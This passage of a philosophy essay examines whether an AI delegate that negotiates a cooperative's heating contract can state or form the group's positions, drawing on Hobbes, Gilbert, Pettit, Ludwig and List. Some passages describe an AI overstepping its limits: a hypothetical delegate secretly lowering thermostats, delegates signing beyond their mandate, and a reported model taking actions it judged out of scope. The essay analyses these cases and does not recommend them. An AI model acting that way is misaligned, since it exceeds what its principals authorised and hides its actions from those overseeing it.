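Gilbert may, however, be describing only the usual case. If Jane's readiness in advance is enough to bind her to Tom's choice, then Jane's and Tom's readiness in advance should be enough to bind them both to the sister's choice. This seems a reasonable extension of the account, and it would let an outsider create a new commitment. But the extension covers the delegate only if the delegate, like the sister, can make a choice in the relevant sense. The decision rule doesn't require the delegate to make such a choice, so it is the safer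 description of what the households have done.

Either way, the households owe it to each other to treat the fixed price as the cooperative's preference when dealing with the supplier. The two cases differ partly in which attitudes the group can acquire. A coin toss can give a couple a plan, but it can't make them believe that Rome is nicer than Venice, and a rule to follow the delegate has the same limit.

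The difference also affects who can complain to whom. If Tom picks a city that only he likes, Jane can complain that he misused the authority she gave him. If the delegate is a decision rule, a household that dislikes the fixed price can complain to the neighbors who voted for the rule or to the board that left it running, but has no similar complaint against the rule itself.

A rule that refers to a delegate is also less definite than a coin toss. Jane and Tom said in advance what heads and tails would mean, but the supplier can ask the delegate anything. The households have in effect agreed to whatever the delegate replies about heating, up to 60,000 euros a year. Some questions may or may not be about heating, such as whether the supplier may put solar panels on the roof. If the delegate answers one of these, it can be unclear whether the households have committed themselves to anything.

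In a large organization, even the background commitment may be missing. Tuomela objected that a worker on IBM's assembly line has never expressed readiness to hold any view about the company's profits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Gilbert suggests that the joint commitment may exist only within the board, and that a convention then makes the board's beliefs the company's. Members could adopt a similar convention for an AI delegate. But the board's convention starts from a belief the directors already hold jointly, whereas nobody jointly believes the delegate's output. The convention for the delegate would have to create the group's view, so it would again work as a decision rule.

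Stahl (2014), in *The Conditions of Collectivity*, doubts that such commitments are basic. He argues that individual commitments form a collective one only where people share norms of membership, and that sharing these norms depends on authority relations which people establish by recognizing one another. In the cooperative, a raised hand counts as a vote because the households already treat each other as members. If an authority and the people under it must recognize each other, it is doubtful that the delegate qualifies, since it would have to recognize the households as having claims on it. But it can qualify, as a decision rule would, if the households only need to recognize one another as bound by its replies.

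### Pettit on acquiescence

Of the four accounts, Pettit's requires the least of whoever speaks for the group. It starts from Hobbes's picture. In the simplest case, the members establish a single spokesperson, who decides what the group is trying to do and what it takes to be true, revises this when necessary, and assigns the resulting tasks. Her statements constitute the group's views. She has this power because the members acquiesce, that is, they play the parts she gives them and accept that others do so too.

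Some philosophers deny that any representative can do this. Aguisoul (2022), in *Group Belief*, argues that to represent is to present something that was already there. On his view, an American president speaking for the country has to repeat what most Americans believe, and the president's own opinion is irrelevant. The delegate could then only report the households' opinions, and most households have no opinion about the tariff. Aguisoul would presumably say that the cooperative has no belief about which tariff is better. He may be right about belief, but a group needs a position to negotiate, and it can't wait for a majority to form an opinion on every clause. Pettit's account at least explains how the group could have a position.

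Members must acquiesce intentionally, but only in a weak sense. Pettit gives the example of someone who climbs in dangerous mountains even though she foresees and regrets the risk to her health. She takes the risk knowingly, though it isn't her aim. A household that pays its monthly charge, knowing that the money goes to a contract the delegate negotiated, supports the contract in the same way, even if it wishes the contract didn't exist. Its acquiescence also needn't be voluntary.

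Acquiescence requires knowledge, though. Pettit assumes that people don't form group agents automatically, through a mechanism that works without their knowledge. A flock of birds can find food together in that way, because each bird moves toward any food it detects and stays close to its neighbors. Suppose the delegate also controlled the thermostats and secretly lowered them at night to keep the building's consumption within the contract's limits. The households would act as if they had accepted those limits, but they wouldn't have acquiesced in anything.

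It is fairly easy for an AI delegate to serve as a voice of this kind. Pettit allows that a group's voice can come from a procedure instead of a person, and one of his examples is majority voting, which he describes as an algorithmic function of the members' views. A vote count has no mind, and yet members can follow it. The delegate's authority would then be a status function, like a banknote's value, which exists only because people collectively accept it. One might object that members produce a vote count themselves, which isn't true of the delegate's replies. But they don't produce a spokesperson's words either. (Pettit thinks that most groups have to construct their voice more actively than this.)

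The delegate may not have to be the voice. A spokesperson can also exercise control indirectly, by letting routines handle particular cases and stepping in when something goes wrong. The cooperative's board seems to do much the same, since it instructs the delegate and can suspend it. On this description, the board is the voice that the households follow, and the delegate is one of its routines. The fixed price is the cooperative's preference on both descriptions, but treating the delegate as a routine requires evidence that the board really supervises it.

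Pettit warns that in the simple case, where everyone follows one person's directions, it may be misleading to call the result a group agent, because it might just be one person with many helpers. The same could happen with a delegate that decided everything, from the heating to who may buy an apartment. What people called the cooperative might then be just the delegate, or the company that runs it, spending the money of 40 households. A delegate that handles only the heating, under a board that can suspend it, is very different.

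### Dissenters, newcomers and habits

Each of the accounts can explain why the nine dissenting households are bound. For Hobbes and Gilbert, the households are bound because they accepted the general meeting's votes when they joined. For Tuomela, they are informed members who ought to accept what people in the right positions have accepted, whether or not they do. For Pettit, they go along with the arrangement as long as they pay their share and let the delegate's replies stand. None of this requires them to agree, so a dissenter can tell the neighbors that she personally would have taken the variable price.

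The accounts differ when dissenters stop cooperating. Suppose one of the nine refuses to pay for heating under the new contract. For Hobbes and Gilbert, that household is breaking an obligation it still has. Pettit says that the spokesperson's voice binds members insofar as they don't leave or try to start a revolt, and a refusal to pay seems to count as a very small revolt. One household can't undo the cooperative's position this way, but if 25 of the 40 refused, the members would hardly be following the delegate, whatever the minutes recorded. It is hard to say at what number between one and 25 the delegate would lose its authority. This is a weakness of relying on acquiescence alone, but it also makes the account more realistic than the others, since a resolution that most members ignore doesn't settle much.

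Suppose a household buys an apartment a year after the vote. On Hobbes's account, it has to give its own consent, which it can do by signing a membership agreement that accepts the bylaws and existing resolutions. If someone inherits an apartment and signs nothing, Hobbes would have trouble explaining how the delegate's replies count as the heir's. Gilbert requires less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, she holds that people can express their readiness at different times and that silence is often enough. A newcomer who sits through the delegate's annual report without objecting may therefore join the commitment, if everyone understands what the newcomer's silence means.

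Tuomela's third condition covers only adequately informed members, so a newcomer who hasn't been told about the delegate doesn't prevent the cooperative from having a view. But Pettit explicitly requires both founders and latecomers to acquiesce, and the newcomer can't do that until she knows about the arrangement. The cooperative should be able to satisfy all four accounts with little effort by describing the delegate on one page of the membership agreement and having every new household sign it.

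Habit is the hardest case. Suppose there was never a vote. The chair of the board started using an AI system to answer the supplier's routine emails. At first it confirmed meter readings. Later it agreed to new payment dates, and after two years it chose a tariff. The treasurer paid the bills and nobody complained.

Hobbes's account is the least favorable to the system. For him, to act by authority is to act by commission or license, and nobody with a right to choose the tariff had given the system either. The chair may have had authority over correspondence, but he couldn't pass on more than he had. If the supplier asked for proof of authority, the system would have none to show. The general meeting could perhaps still adopt the tariff as its own afterwards. Hobbes similarly allows people who lose their reason to become the authors of what they did in the meantime, if they recover and judge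 it reasonable.

The other accounts give habit a larger role in authorizing the system. Tuomela's rules can be informal, so the system could come to hold a position without any resolution. But his conditions concern what members ought to accept, which a regularity in their behavior doesn't establish. If a director wrote to the supplier about tariffs himself and the others told him that this was the system's job, that would be better evidence. For Gilbert, two years of silence could express readiness if what the system was doing was common knowledge. For Pettit, no founding act is necessary, and the households' continuing cooperation could be enough.

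All three therefore depend on what the households knew. If they thought the chair was writing the emails, their silence shows at most that they accepted the chair's decisions. Even if they knew about the system, they may have known only that it confirmed meter readings, which doesn't show that they would let it choose a tariff. Anyone judging such a case should look at the letters the households received, the minutes that mention the system, and any objections, though this evidence is much harder to produce than the record of a vote.

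| Account | What it requires | Can an AI delegate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Every member consents to a common representative, or to an assembly that can appoint one by majority. The actor keeps to its commission. | Largely. It can bind the members, but nobody can hold it to an agreement that it makes without authority. |
| Tuomela | Operative members or their representatives jointly and intentionally accept the view in their positions. Other informed members accept it or ought to. The group mutually believes this. | Doubtful if the delegate itself has to accept the view. Yes if the board can accept its choices in advance. |
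| Gilbert | A background joint commitment lets one or some of the parties create a new commitment for all. | Not as a party. The members can commit themselves to following its replies as a decision rule, with nearly the same effect. |
| Pettit | All members knowingly go along with the voice that speaks for the group, willingly or not. | Yes, as long as they know what its role is and continue to go along. |

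## Deciding whether the role needs an agent to fill it

The households can treat the delegate's replies as the results of a decision rule, such as a coin toss, which requires only that the delegate produce them. But under the resolution the delegate negotiates and states the cooperative's position, which sounds more like the job of a lawyer or a press officer. Kirk Ludwig, whose house sale and chess club examples come from a general theory of acting through others, holds that only an agent can do such a job. An agent, roughly, is something that can act intentionally. If he is right, the delegate's standing depends on whether it is an agent as well as on who authorized it.

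### How a spokesperson's words become the group's

*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) starts from the fact that people can do some things only intentionally, such as searching for lost keys or playing chess. Two people who had never heard of chess could, by coincidence, move the pieces in a pattern that matches a legal game. They still wouldn't be playing chess, because that requires producing the pattern by following the rules on purpose.

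The rules of chess are therefore constitutive, meaning that playing chess consists partly in intentionally following them. Traffic laws are regulative, since people would drive without them. Ludwig thinks the contrast is less deep than it looks, because any set of rules becomes constitutive once people define an activity by it. If a "parliamentary meeting" means one held under Robert's Rules of Order, a standard American manual of procedure, people can't hold one without those rules, though they can still hold a meeting. Similarly, the households could always talk to a supplier about heating, but a message can be the cooperative's official position only under some set of rules.

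The rules of chess specify how a rook moves, but not which objects are rooks. Two players who have lost a rook can use a bottle cap instead, as long as they both treat it as the rook. The bottle cap then has a status function, which it can perform only because the players collectively accept that it has that function, whereas a gun can fire whether or not anyone accepts that it is a gun. For Ludwig, this acceptance consists in the players' intending to play together with the same objects in the same roles, and they don't need to have discussed it.

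Some status functions belong to agents who fulfill them by exercising their own agency. Ludwig calls these status roles, and his examples include judges, goalkeepers and senators. A person can have a status function without having a status role. If chess players make someone stand on the board as the white king, for example, he has the king's status function but contributes only his location.

A spokesperson has a status role. Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, explains how her words become the group's announcement. In the simplest case, it happens roughly like this:

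1. The group chooses someone by a procedure its members accept and gives her a message.
2. The group and its audience share a convention that when the chosen person speaks in her role, her words present the group's position.
3. She utters the message in circumstances in which the audience can tell that she is speaking in her role.
4. Because of the convention, her utterance has the status function of being the group's announcement.
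5. The announcement commits the group to acting in accordance with the message.

The group could do without a spokesperson. Its members could take turns reading out the message one word at a time, though Ludwig notes that this would be inefficient. A spokesperson doesn't have to believe the message. She only has to be sincere in conveying that the group wanted to say it, and if the message is false, people blame the group.

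The convention includes the audience as well as the group. If a supplier mistakes the delegate's emails for spam, the cooperative has announced nothing to that supplier, even if the households voted properly. The board could prevent this by sending suppliers a short letter explaining what the delegate is.

### What every member contributes

Ludwig claims that all the members of a group are agents of what their proxy does, not just those who chose the proxy. A member contributes causally if her action helps bring about the proxy's announcement. She contributes constitutively if her action is part of what the announcement consists in, just as each person in a ring around a house is part of surrounding it. An utterance is a group's announcement only because the group authorized it, so everyone who takes part in the authorization contributes in both ways. In the chess club, this includes members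 who voted for a different spokesperson, because they took part in the vote and accept the result.

The claim also holds if the members let a board choose the spokesperson, because her announcements still depend on the power they gave the board. People who join later are harder to include, since they didn't take part in any vote. Ludwig answers that an organization exists only because its members accept its roles, and that joining it means accepting those roles, much as people accept a contract without reading the fine print. A household that buys an apartment next year would therefore help to constitute the delegate's replies.

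Authorization also explains why Ludwig doesn't count a guardian as a proxy. When a court-appointed guardian of a child's property sells the child's house, people say that she acted for the child, but not that the child sold the house, because the child didn't authorize anyone. If a city government installed a delegate in the cooperative against the households' will, the delegate's contracts might bind them by law, but the delegate wouldn't be their proxy.

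Jennifer Lackey, who uses the Philip Morris case against joint acceptance accounts, objects that a spokesperson doesn't need this much acceptance. In her example, as Ludwig reports it, a police department appoints a woman as its spokesperson. She is still the spokesperson if a sexist audience ignores her, and even if the department's own officers are sexist too and refuse to accept her. So it seems that neither the audience nor the members have to accept the arrangement.

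Ludwig replies that we have to look beyond the department. The chief of police appoints the spokesperson under a power granted by the legal system, which a whole community sustains. The officers know she has the job, but they resent it and fail to do their part. It would be different in a village where everyone, including the chief, refused to deal with her and adopted a man as spokesperson by common consent. He would then be the spokesperson in practice, although she would still hold the role by rule.

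The reply seems right about who the spokesperson is, but it shows how little a member can contribute. The hostile officers contribute only by taking jobs in a department whose chief has this power. That may be enough for her to speak in their name, but they would contribute just as much even if they did everything they could to obstruct her.

The reply also helps an AI delegate less than it helps the spokeswoman. Courts, newspapers and other officials will recognize her even if the officers don't. The delegate may have no such community outside the cooperative to sustain its role. The law may even be an obstacle, as Kazakhstan's financial regulator believes it is to SKAI's seat on a board. Ludwig compares a spokesperson whom the authorities refuse to meet with someone who proposes using certain objects as chess pieces and finds nobody to play with. If no supplier will negotiate with software,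 the delegate is in the same position. The board could get around this by having the chair confirm the delegate's commitments in writing, though the delegate would then only be drafting them.

### A proxy or a decision rule

If the holder of a status role has to fulfill it through her own agency, the delegate can be the cooperative's proxy only if it has the kind of agency the role requires. If it does, its choice of the fixed price counts as the cooperative's choice, just as a manager's choice of an applicant counts as the company's. If it doesn't, its replies can still settle what the cooperative prefers, but only as the results of a decision rule, like a lottery for a parking space.

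Ludwig's view of lotteries suggests that the group would no longer be making the decision itself. When a committee takes a roll-call vote, the members jointly decide something and declare it in the same act, so he counts the vote as a speech act of the group. He doesn't count flipping a coin or drawing straws as one, because these make the decision depend on chance from the group's point of view, so the group doesn't do the deciding.

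But even if the delegate isn't an agent, its choice can reflect the households' policy, which a coin toss can't do. Suppose the resolution had contained a formula under which the cooperative prefers a fixed price whenever it is at most 5% higher than the current variable price. Nobody would have to decide anything when an offer arrived, yet the result would carry out a policy that the households chose for its merits. A delegate with instructions to keep costs predictable is closer to this formula than to a lottery, because the households know roughly what its choice depends on, though they couldn't calculate it in advance.

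The delegate also differs from a press release or a notice on a website. Ludwig counts these as ways for a group to speak because authorized people write or post them, usually behind the scenes. Nobody in the cooperative wrote or approved the reply about the fixed price.

A proxy differs from a recording in whom "I" and "me" refer to. If Obama had recorded a denial about "any White House official under me," "me" would have referred to Obama. If his spokesman Kevin Lewis had used those words, people would have taken "me" to refer to Lewis, as Ludwig points out, because a proxy speaks in a context of her own. Similarly, when the delegate writes "I will have to ask the board," the supplier takes "I" to mean the delegate, so the delegate isn't a recording of anyone. This doesn't make it an agent, though, since a ticket machine can display "I am out of order" without being one.

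Agency might not be enough either. Ludwig distinguishes roles that people accept from roles that others impose on them, such as that of a prisoner of war, and he counts the proxy's role among the accepted ones. An AI system might pursue goals without ever having accepted its job, because its developer trained it to comply. This might not matter much. Kidnappers who force a hostage to read out their demands have made those demands, even though the hostage never agreed to speak for them. But it would be unwise to let the hostage negotiate for them. Acceptance seems to matter more when a job involves more discretion, because the group then relies on the holder to use that discretion on its behalf.

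### List's comparison of groups and AI systems

To decide which side of the dilemma the delegate falls on, one needs a test for agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, offers one that doesn't assume that agents are human. On his definition, an intentional agent meets at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
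- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

A person who goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes she will find some there meets all three conditions. List thinks that firms and states also meet them, and that AI systems can. He suggests treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social instead of electronic.

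List's argument for taking group agents literally builds on the familiar point that attributing attitudes to groups helps to explain what organizations do. He argues that if we can't explain how something behaves without calling it an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. Similar reasoning applies to AI systems. A supplier who wants to predict what the delegate will do will probably do best to suppose that it wants a low bill and believes that gas prices are rising, since studying the billions of numbers inside the model won't help her much.

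List discusses Daniel Dennett's view that an agent is simply anything whose behavior people can usefully predict in this way. List considers such predictability good evidence of agency, but he thinks that something is an agent only if it really has the states in question. The delegate might well pass Dennett's test already, but on List's view somebody would also have to find out what goes on inside it.

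If List is right, non-human proxies are already common. For example, the cooperative could hire a property management company to negotiate for it, and on his view the company is itself a non-human agent. Ludwig agrees that a group can serve as a proxy, but he wouldn't accept this as a precedent for AI, because he thinks a group does so through the agency of its members, and an AI system has no members. List himself notes that people make up a group agent but typically only design and start an AI system. The comparison will therefore mainly persuade people who already think that groups are agents in their own right.

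### Which conditions systems meet in 2026

An AI delegate of this kind would probably run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts text because developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train the model further for other purposes, and the task a system learned from doesn't fully describe what it can do. So one can't dismiss the delegate as only a text predictor.

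One can't infer much from the system's fluency either. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. List expects anything that does well in such a test to be interpretable as an agent too. But a model can do well on a test for the wrong reasons, for instance because the questions were in its training data, and slight changes in wording can make it do much worse.

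List's condition about acting is the easiest to meet. The delegate sends emails, compares offers and commits the cooperative to payments, whereas a model that only answers questions does little in the world. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), agency comes in different kinds and levels and can give AI systems capacities that passive ones lack.

There is also some evidence of internal representations. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. To get this right, the model has to keep track of the plural "keys," although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether a model uses information about number rather than merely containing it, researchers in one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe erased this information from the model's internal activity. The model then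 got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that models have internal states that carry information and guide what they write, but it falls far short of showing that a model can have a belief about the heating market.

Goals are the most doubtful. Developers train models toward answers that people rank as helpful, honest and harmless, and the board adds an instruction to keep costs predictable. The delegate may then have the goal of keeping costs predictable, or it may merely produce text that usually follows such an instruction. The board can get some evidence by reordering or rewording the same two offers, and then by changing something that should matter, such as how long the supplier guarantees the price. If the delegate's choice changes with the wording but not with the guarantee, the board has little reason to attribute that goal to it.

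So AI systems of 2026 plausibly meet List's conditions to some degree, at least when they can act through email and other tools. But these conditions are fairly weak. List allows that animals can meet them, and a sheepdog surely has beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them. But it couldn't close the sale of a house, even if the owner named it in a power of attorney. Ludwig expects the holder of a status role to exercise her agency in it self-consciously, which presumably requires some understanding that she is acting for someone else. Unlike the sheepdog, the delegate can describe its role accurately and usually keep to it. It is much harder to establish whether the delegate understands the role, and an experiment about verbs and subjects doesn't settle that.

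### What a machine does when it speaks

Some philosophers who approach the problem through assertion, the act of telling someone that something is so, treat a machine's output as speech by proxy for people. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Nickel (2013) and Green and Michel (2022) take this view and hold a chatbot's owners responsible for what it says. In other versions, the machine speaks for its designers or for whoever deploys it. The paper itself argues that people can't help attributing the speech to the chatbot.

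When a group uses the machine, it matters which of these people it speaks for. The reply about the fixed price could in theory be the speech of the delegate's developer, the company that runs it, or the cooperative. The developer has no opinion about the tariff, and the supplier isn't asking for the developer's opinion. On Ludwig's account, the reply can only be the cooperative's, because the cooperative gave the authorization and the supplier knows that the reply states the cooperative's position. These views also use "proxy" more loosely than Ludwig does. If the machine has no agency, its owners speak through it as people speak through a letter, except that no person wrote the reply.

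Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, ask what a machine would need to assert something itself. They require that its outputs have the function of describing how things are. They also require that those who interact with it can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't produce such descriptions. One trained further to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may do so, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that people still can't sanction it. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so newer systems might conceivably be different, though it isn't obvious that they are. The board can suspend the delegate, but it is hard to say whether that would sanction it or just switch it off.

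This objection is much weaker when the delegate speaks for a group. A spokesperson doesn't assert in her own voice what she says for her principal. Ludwig mentions a spokesman who denied that a decision about a Mr. Fitzgerald had ever come before President Nixon. If Nixon knew this was false, it was Nixon who lied. Likewise, the supplier can sanction the cooperative by suing it or refusing to deal with it again, even if nobody can sanction the delegate. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right, the delegate can't itself vouch for anything, such as having checked every clause of the contract.

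A compromise is to say that chatbots make "proto-assertions," which fall short of full assertions. Its defenders find strong reasons both for and against the claim that chatbots can assert things, and they don't think the proxy view resolves the conflict. They argue for the new category by looking at how assertion develops in people. Proto-assertion would probably be enough for voicing a group's decisions. For example, if a mother sends her small child to tell a visitor that she'll be down in a minute, the visitor can hold the mother to it.

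But few parents would let a small child choose the heating tariff, because they don't trust the child's judgment, not because of anything to do with speech. The debate about assertion therefore bears mainly on whether the delegate can voice a position. When the delegate chooses the position, the households need to know whether it chooses well and whether they have agreed to be bound by its choice. A theory of assertion doesn't address either question.

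### Where the difference matters

The cooperative is committed to the fixed price whether or not the delegate is an agent, even if nobody can establish which. Agency also matters little for belief, since members can trust a source that isn't an agent, such as a thermometer.

Whether the delegate is an agent does affect what the cooperative did intentionally. Ludwig discusses a club that lets its president hire office staff. If she hires John Smith, the club has hired him, but the members didn't share an intention to hire him in particular. People may still say that the club hired him intentionally, meaning that someone with the power to hire for the club did so on purpose. If the cooperative's delegate is an agent, one can say in the same sense that the cooperative chose the fixed price intentionally. If the delegate is a decision rule, nobody chose the fixed price on purpose, and the households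 intended only to get some tariff within the limits they had set. The cooperative then has a preference that it never intentionally chose. This is harmless in a heating contract, but it could matter in a dispute about whether the cooperative had meant to shut out a particular supplier.

The difference is larger when someone asks for reasons. A coin has no reason for landing heads, but if the supplier asks why the cooperative wants a fixed price, the delegate will answer, perhaps by writing that many of the households live on pensions. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that asserting a claim is an action and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. If people can't hold a machine responsible for its actions, they can't hold it to account for the quality of its claims either. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* draws on the philosopher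 Jürgen Habermas and also denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents. A chatbot adapts to what its users write, but it doesn't reflect on norms and change its own conduct in response.

List is more optimistic. Well-organized companies can already respond to moral criticism, for example through ethics committees, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't do so by other means, though he didn't claim in 2021 that any existing system could. Building such a system is difficult. List proposes moral agency as one of the conditions for using autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, and *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* criticizes this requirement as too demanding.

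The cooperative doesn't have to wait for this debate to end. The board can test whether the pensions affected the choice by asking the delegate to choose again on the assumption that no household lives on one. If the delegate still picks the fixed price, its explanation is suspect, though other reasons could have been enough on their own. If the explanation holds up, the board can adopt it and defend it to the households and the supplier, so that people stand behind the cooperative's reason whether or not the delegate is an agent.

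Ordinary decision rules fail when an unforeseen question comes up. If the supplier withdraws the variable tariff and offers a heat pump instead, a coin toss between the fixed and variable tariffs is useless. A human proxy would use her judgment or say she had to ask the board. The AI delegate can produce either kind of reply whether or not it is an agent, so comparing it to a lottery seems strained.

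But the delegate may not have authority on every question it can answer. A good human proxy recognizes where her job ends, but if the delegate is a decision rule, the households have to determine this themselves. The more doubtful the delegate's agency is, the more exactly they should state which replies they will honor. For example, they could resolve that the cooperative accepts the delegate's choice among written tariff offers of up to three years, and that any other reply is only a proposal to the board. That resolution would work whether the delegate is a proxy or a decision rule, so the households wouldn't need to know which it is.

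## Comparing its statements with its mandate

Even if the households state carefully which replies they will honor, someone will eventually have to compare a particular reply with what they authorized. A proxy's mandate consists of the subjects, limits and purposes within which it may act. In the cooperative's case, the subject is heating, the limit is 60,000 euros a year, and the board has added the purpose of keeping costs predictable. How closely a reply must match the mandate depends on how much freedom the delegate has in what it says.

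### Set words and free answers

Comparing a proxy's statements with its mandate is easiest when the proxy only repeats a text. According to Ludwig, the principal can then disown everything that departs from the script. If the board gives the delegate a two-line statement refusing gas and the delegate adds a third line about solar panels, the cooperative has refused gas and taken no position on solar panels.

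Most spokespeople have more freedom. Ludwig compares such a spokesperson to a ghostwriter, who learns what her principal thinks and then decides how to put it and how much to say. The ghostwriter often explains things better than her principal does.

A spokesperson's principal can't have intended every sentence she says, so Ludwig separates the gist of her statements from the details. In 2015 Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, explained on television how the Obama administration planned to defeat the Islamic State. She began, "I think there's a few stages here," and described the first as getting the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. It would be accurate to report that the administration claimed to have a plan with several stages, but silly to report that it claimed that Harf thinks there are a few stages. On this account, a principal asserts what it meant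 to convey and whatever straightforwardly follows from that. The rest is the spokesperson's contribution, and the principal can disown it. For example, when Sean Spicer told reporters in 2017 that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons, nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to that claim.

Suppose the delegate writes that the cooperative "would rather pay a little more than risk a bad winter." The gist is that the cooperative prefers a fixed price. If the supplier raises its fixed price by 15% and quotes the phrase "a little more," the board can fairly answer that it never meant to say how much more.

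Principals can abuse this freedom. Ludwig describes an interview in which a reporter asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokesperson for Trump, whether Trump believed Obama's denial that he had ordered surveillance of Trump. She said that she didn't believe the denial herself and that she couldn't speak for the president. Viewers could easily take her opinion for the administration's, and the administration could later deny that it was. A vague mandate gives a principal the same opportunity. The cooperative could keep the delegate's good bargains and blame the software for the bad ones. Before accepting a disavowal, one should ask whether the board would also have disowned the reply if it had turned out well. The board can avoid much of this problem by having the delegate label the replies that state the cooperative's position, so that everything else counts only as conversation.

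### Attitudes nobody had considered

Suppose the supplier offers a discount of 2,000 euros a year in return for permission to cut the heating for two hours on winter afternoons. No household has ever thought about this, and the delegate refuses. If the board had told the delegate that the heating must run all day in winter, the refusal would follow from that instruction and only spell out a position the cooperative already had. If the delegate's only instruction is to keep costs predictable, neither accepting nor refusing follows from it. On the account of gist and details, the refusal is then the delegate's own contribution, and the cooperative still has no view about cutting the heating on winter afternoons.

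Ludwig notes in a footnote that a spokesperson may also have the authority to make policy for the group. She can then commit the group to something it never intended, because the group gave her the power to commit it by speaking. He models this authority on a general power of attorney, which lets its holder act for someone in most of that person's affairs.

Discretion over wording therefore leaves a group's attitudes unchanged, whereas discretion over policy can add to them. The households let the delegate "state its position on heating," which could grant either kind of discretion. The delegate's reply about the fixed price gave the cooperative a preference if the households had let it make policy on tariffs, but not if they had let it choose only the wording. It is better to settle which they meant before the negotiation starts, since both sides will have an interest in the answer afterwards.

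New attitudes also build on each other. After refusing the afternoon cuts, the delegate might turn down a cheaper tariff a month later because it involves similar cuts, and then choose a more expensive supplier for its reliability. Each reply is consistent with the one before. After a year, the cooperative has a policy of paying extra for uninterrupted heat that nobody proposed or discussed at a meeting. Human negotiators create policies in this way too, but they usually report to meetings where someone may question the policies. The board could get a similar check by having the delegate list, every few months, the positions it has taken on questions the board never discussed.

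### Three ways to depart from a mandate

A delegate can act outside its mandate, misread it, or decide a question it leaves open. These failures affect the group's attitudes differently.

| Failure | Example | Does the cooperative acquire the attitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside the mandate | The delegate agrees to pay 63,000 euros a year. | No, unless the cooperative adopts the agreement later. |
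| Misreading the mandate | The delegate takes "predictable" costs to include a variable price with a monthly cap. | Yes, if the choice is the delegate's to make and stays within the limits. |
| Filling a silence | The households said nothing about payment dates, and the delegate agrees to some. | Yes, if the point is an ordinary part of the job. |

When the delegate acts outside its mandate, the cooperative doesn't acquire the attitude, even if it does nothing. A disavowal only informs the supplier that the cooperative never had it. Ludwig allows a principal to endorse such a statement afterwards, though this doesn't mean that the principal intended it all along. He also suggests that silence may count as endorsement if the principal clearly knows about the statement and has had a chance to disown it. So if the board reads about an unauthorized promise on Monday and says nothing for two months,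 the cooperative may well have accepted it, but through the board's silence rather than the delegate's promise. In the case of the 63,000 euros, even the board's silence may not be enough, because the general meeting set the limit and it is doubtful that five directors can raise it by keeping quiet.

A misreading is harder to judge, because the consequence depends on what the delegate misread. Suppose the households meant 60,000 euros including tax, and the delegate agrees to 60,000 plus tax. If the minutes show that the figure included tax, the agreement is outside the mandate, even though the delegate followed the limit as it understood it. If neither the resolution nor the minutes settle which reading is correct, there may be no fact about which one the households authorized. Ludwig accepts that this leaves some cases without a clear answer.

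The case is different when the delegate misreads a purpose. The board wanted the same bill every month, but the delegate chose a variable price with a cap. If the delegate had the authority to choose the tariff, the cooperative has accepted that tariff, just as a company has hired the applicant its manager chose, even if the manager misunderstood which skills the job needed. The mistake is a good reason to reverse the decision or replace the delegate, but it doesn't void the decision. If the delegate was only reporting the cooperative's decision, the misreading doesn't change the cooperative's view.

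Every mandate leaves some things unmentioned. Suppose a woman sends a friend to buy a used car and doesn't mention the color of the seats. He can presumably choose a car with gray ones, but he can't assume that he may also trade in her motorcycle, which she didn't mention either. A proxy may decide an unmentioned point when the principal would regard it as part of the job rather than as a separate decision.

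Current AI systems may not reliably respect this difference. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it fell short on what the company's head of safety systems called "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests of the related GPT-6 Astra without its standard safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute saw the model sometimes judge an action out of scope and take it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

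### The ten-year contract

Now suppose the delegate agrees to pay 58,000 euros a year for ten years. The contract is about heating, the price is 2,000 euros below the limit, and the costs are highly predictable. But the households did not say how long a contract could last.

One can reasonably argue that the cooperative has accepted the ten-year term. Every heating contract has some length, so the households must have authorized the delegate to agree to one. They set the limit they cared about, and the delegate kept to it. A supplier who read the resolution would find nothing in it that rules out ten years.

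However, permission to choose a length doesn't cover every length, since the same argument would let the delegate sign for fifty years. People who set a limit per year probably expect to review the matter before long. Over ten years, the contract costs 580,000 euros, or 14,500 per household. It would bind households that haven't moved in yet and take the choice of supplier away from the general meeting for a decade. The households would very likely have treated such a commitment as a separate decision if anyone had raised it.

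The second argument seems stronger to an outsider who knows only the resolution, but other evidence could reverse that judgment. This evidence includes the length of the cooperative's previous heating contracts, the lengths local suppliers normally offer, and what people said before the vote. If the last three contracts each ran for ten years, the delegate filled the gap in the resolution in the obvious way, and the cooperative has accepted the term. If they ran for two years, and the supplier also offered a two-year contract, the delegate made a policy decision that nobody had authorized it to make.

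In that case the cooperative has no preference for a ten-year contract. It also can't claim to have accepted the price while remaining undecided about the term, because the supplier offered 58,000 euros in return for ten years. It has only an offer and its delegate's recommendation. Whether the supplier can still enforce the contract, and at whose expense, is a separate question, because a group can be bound by terms it never preferred.

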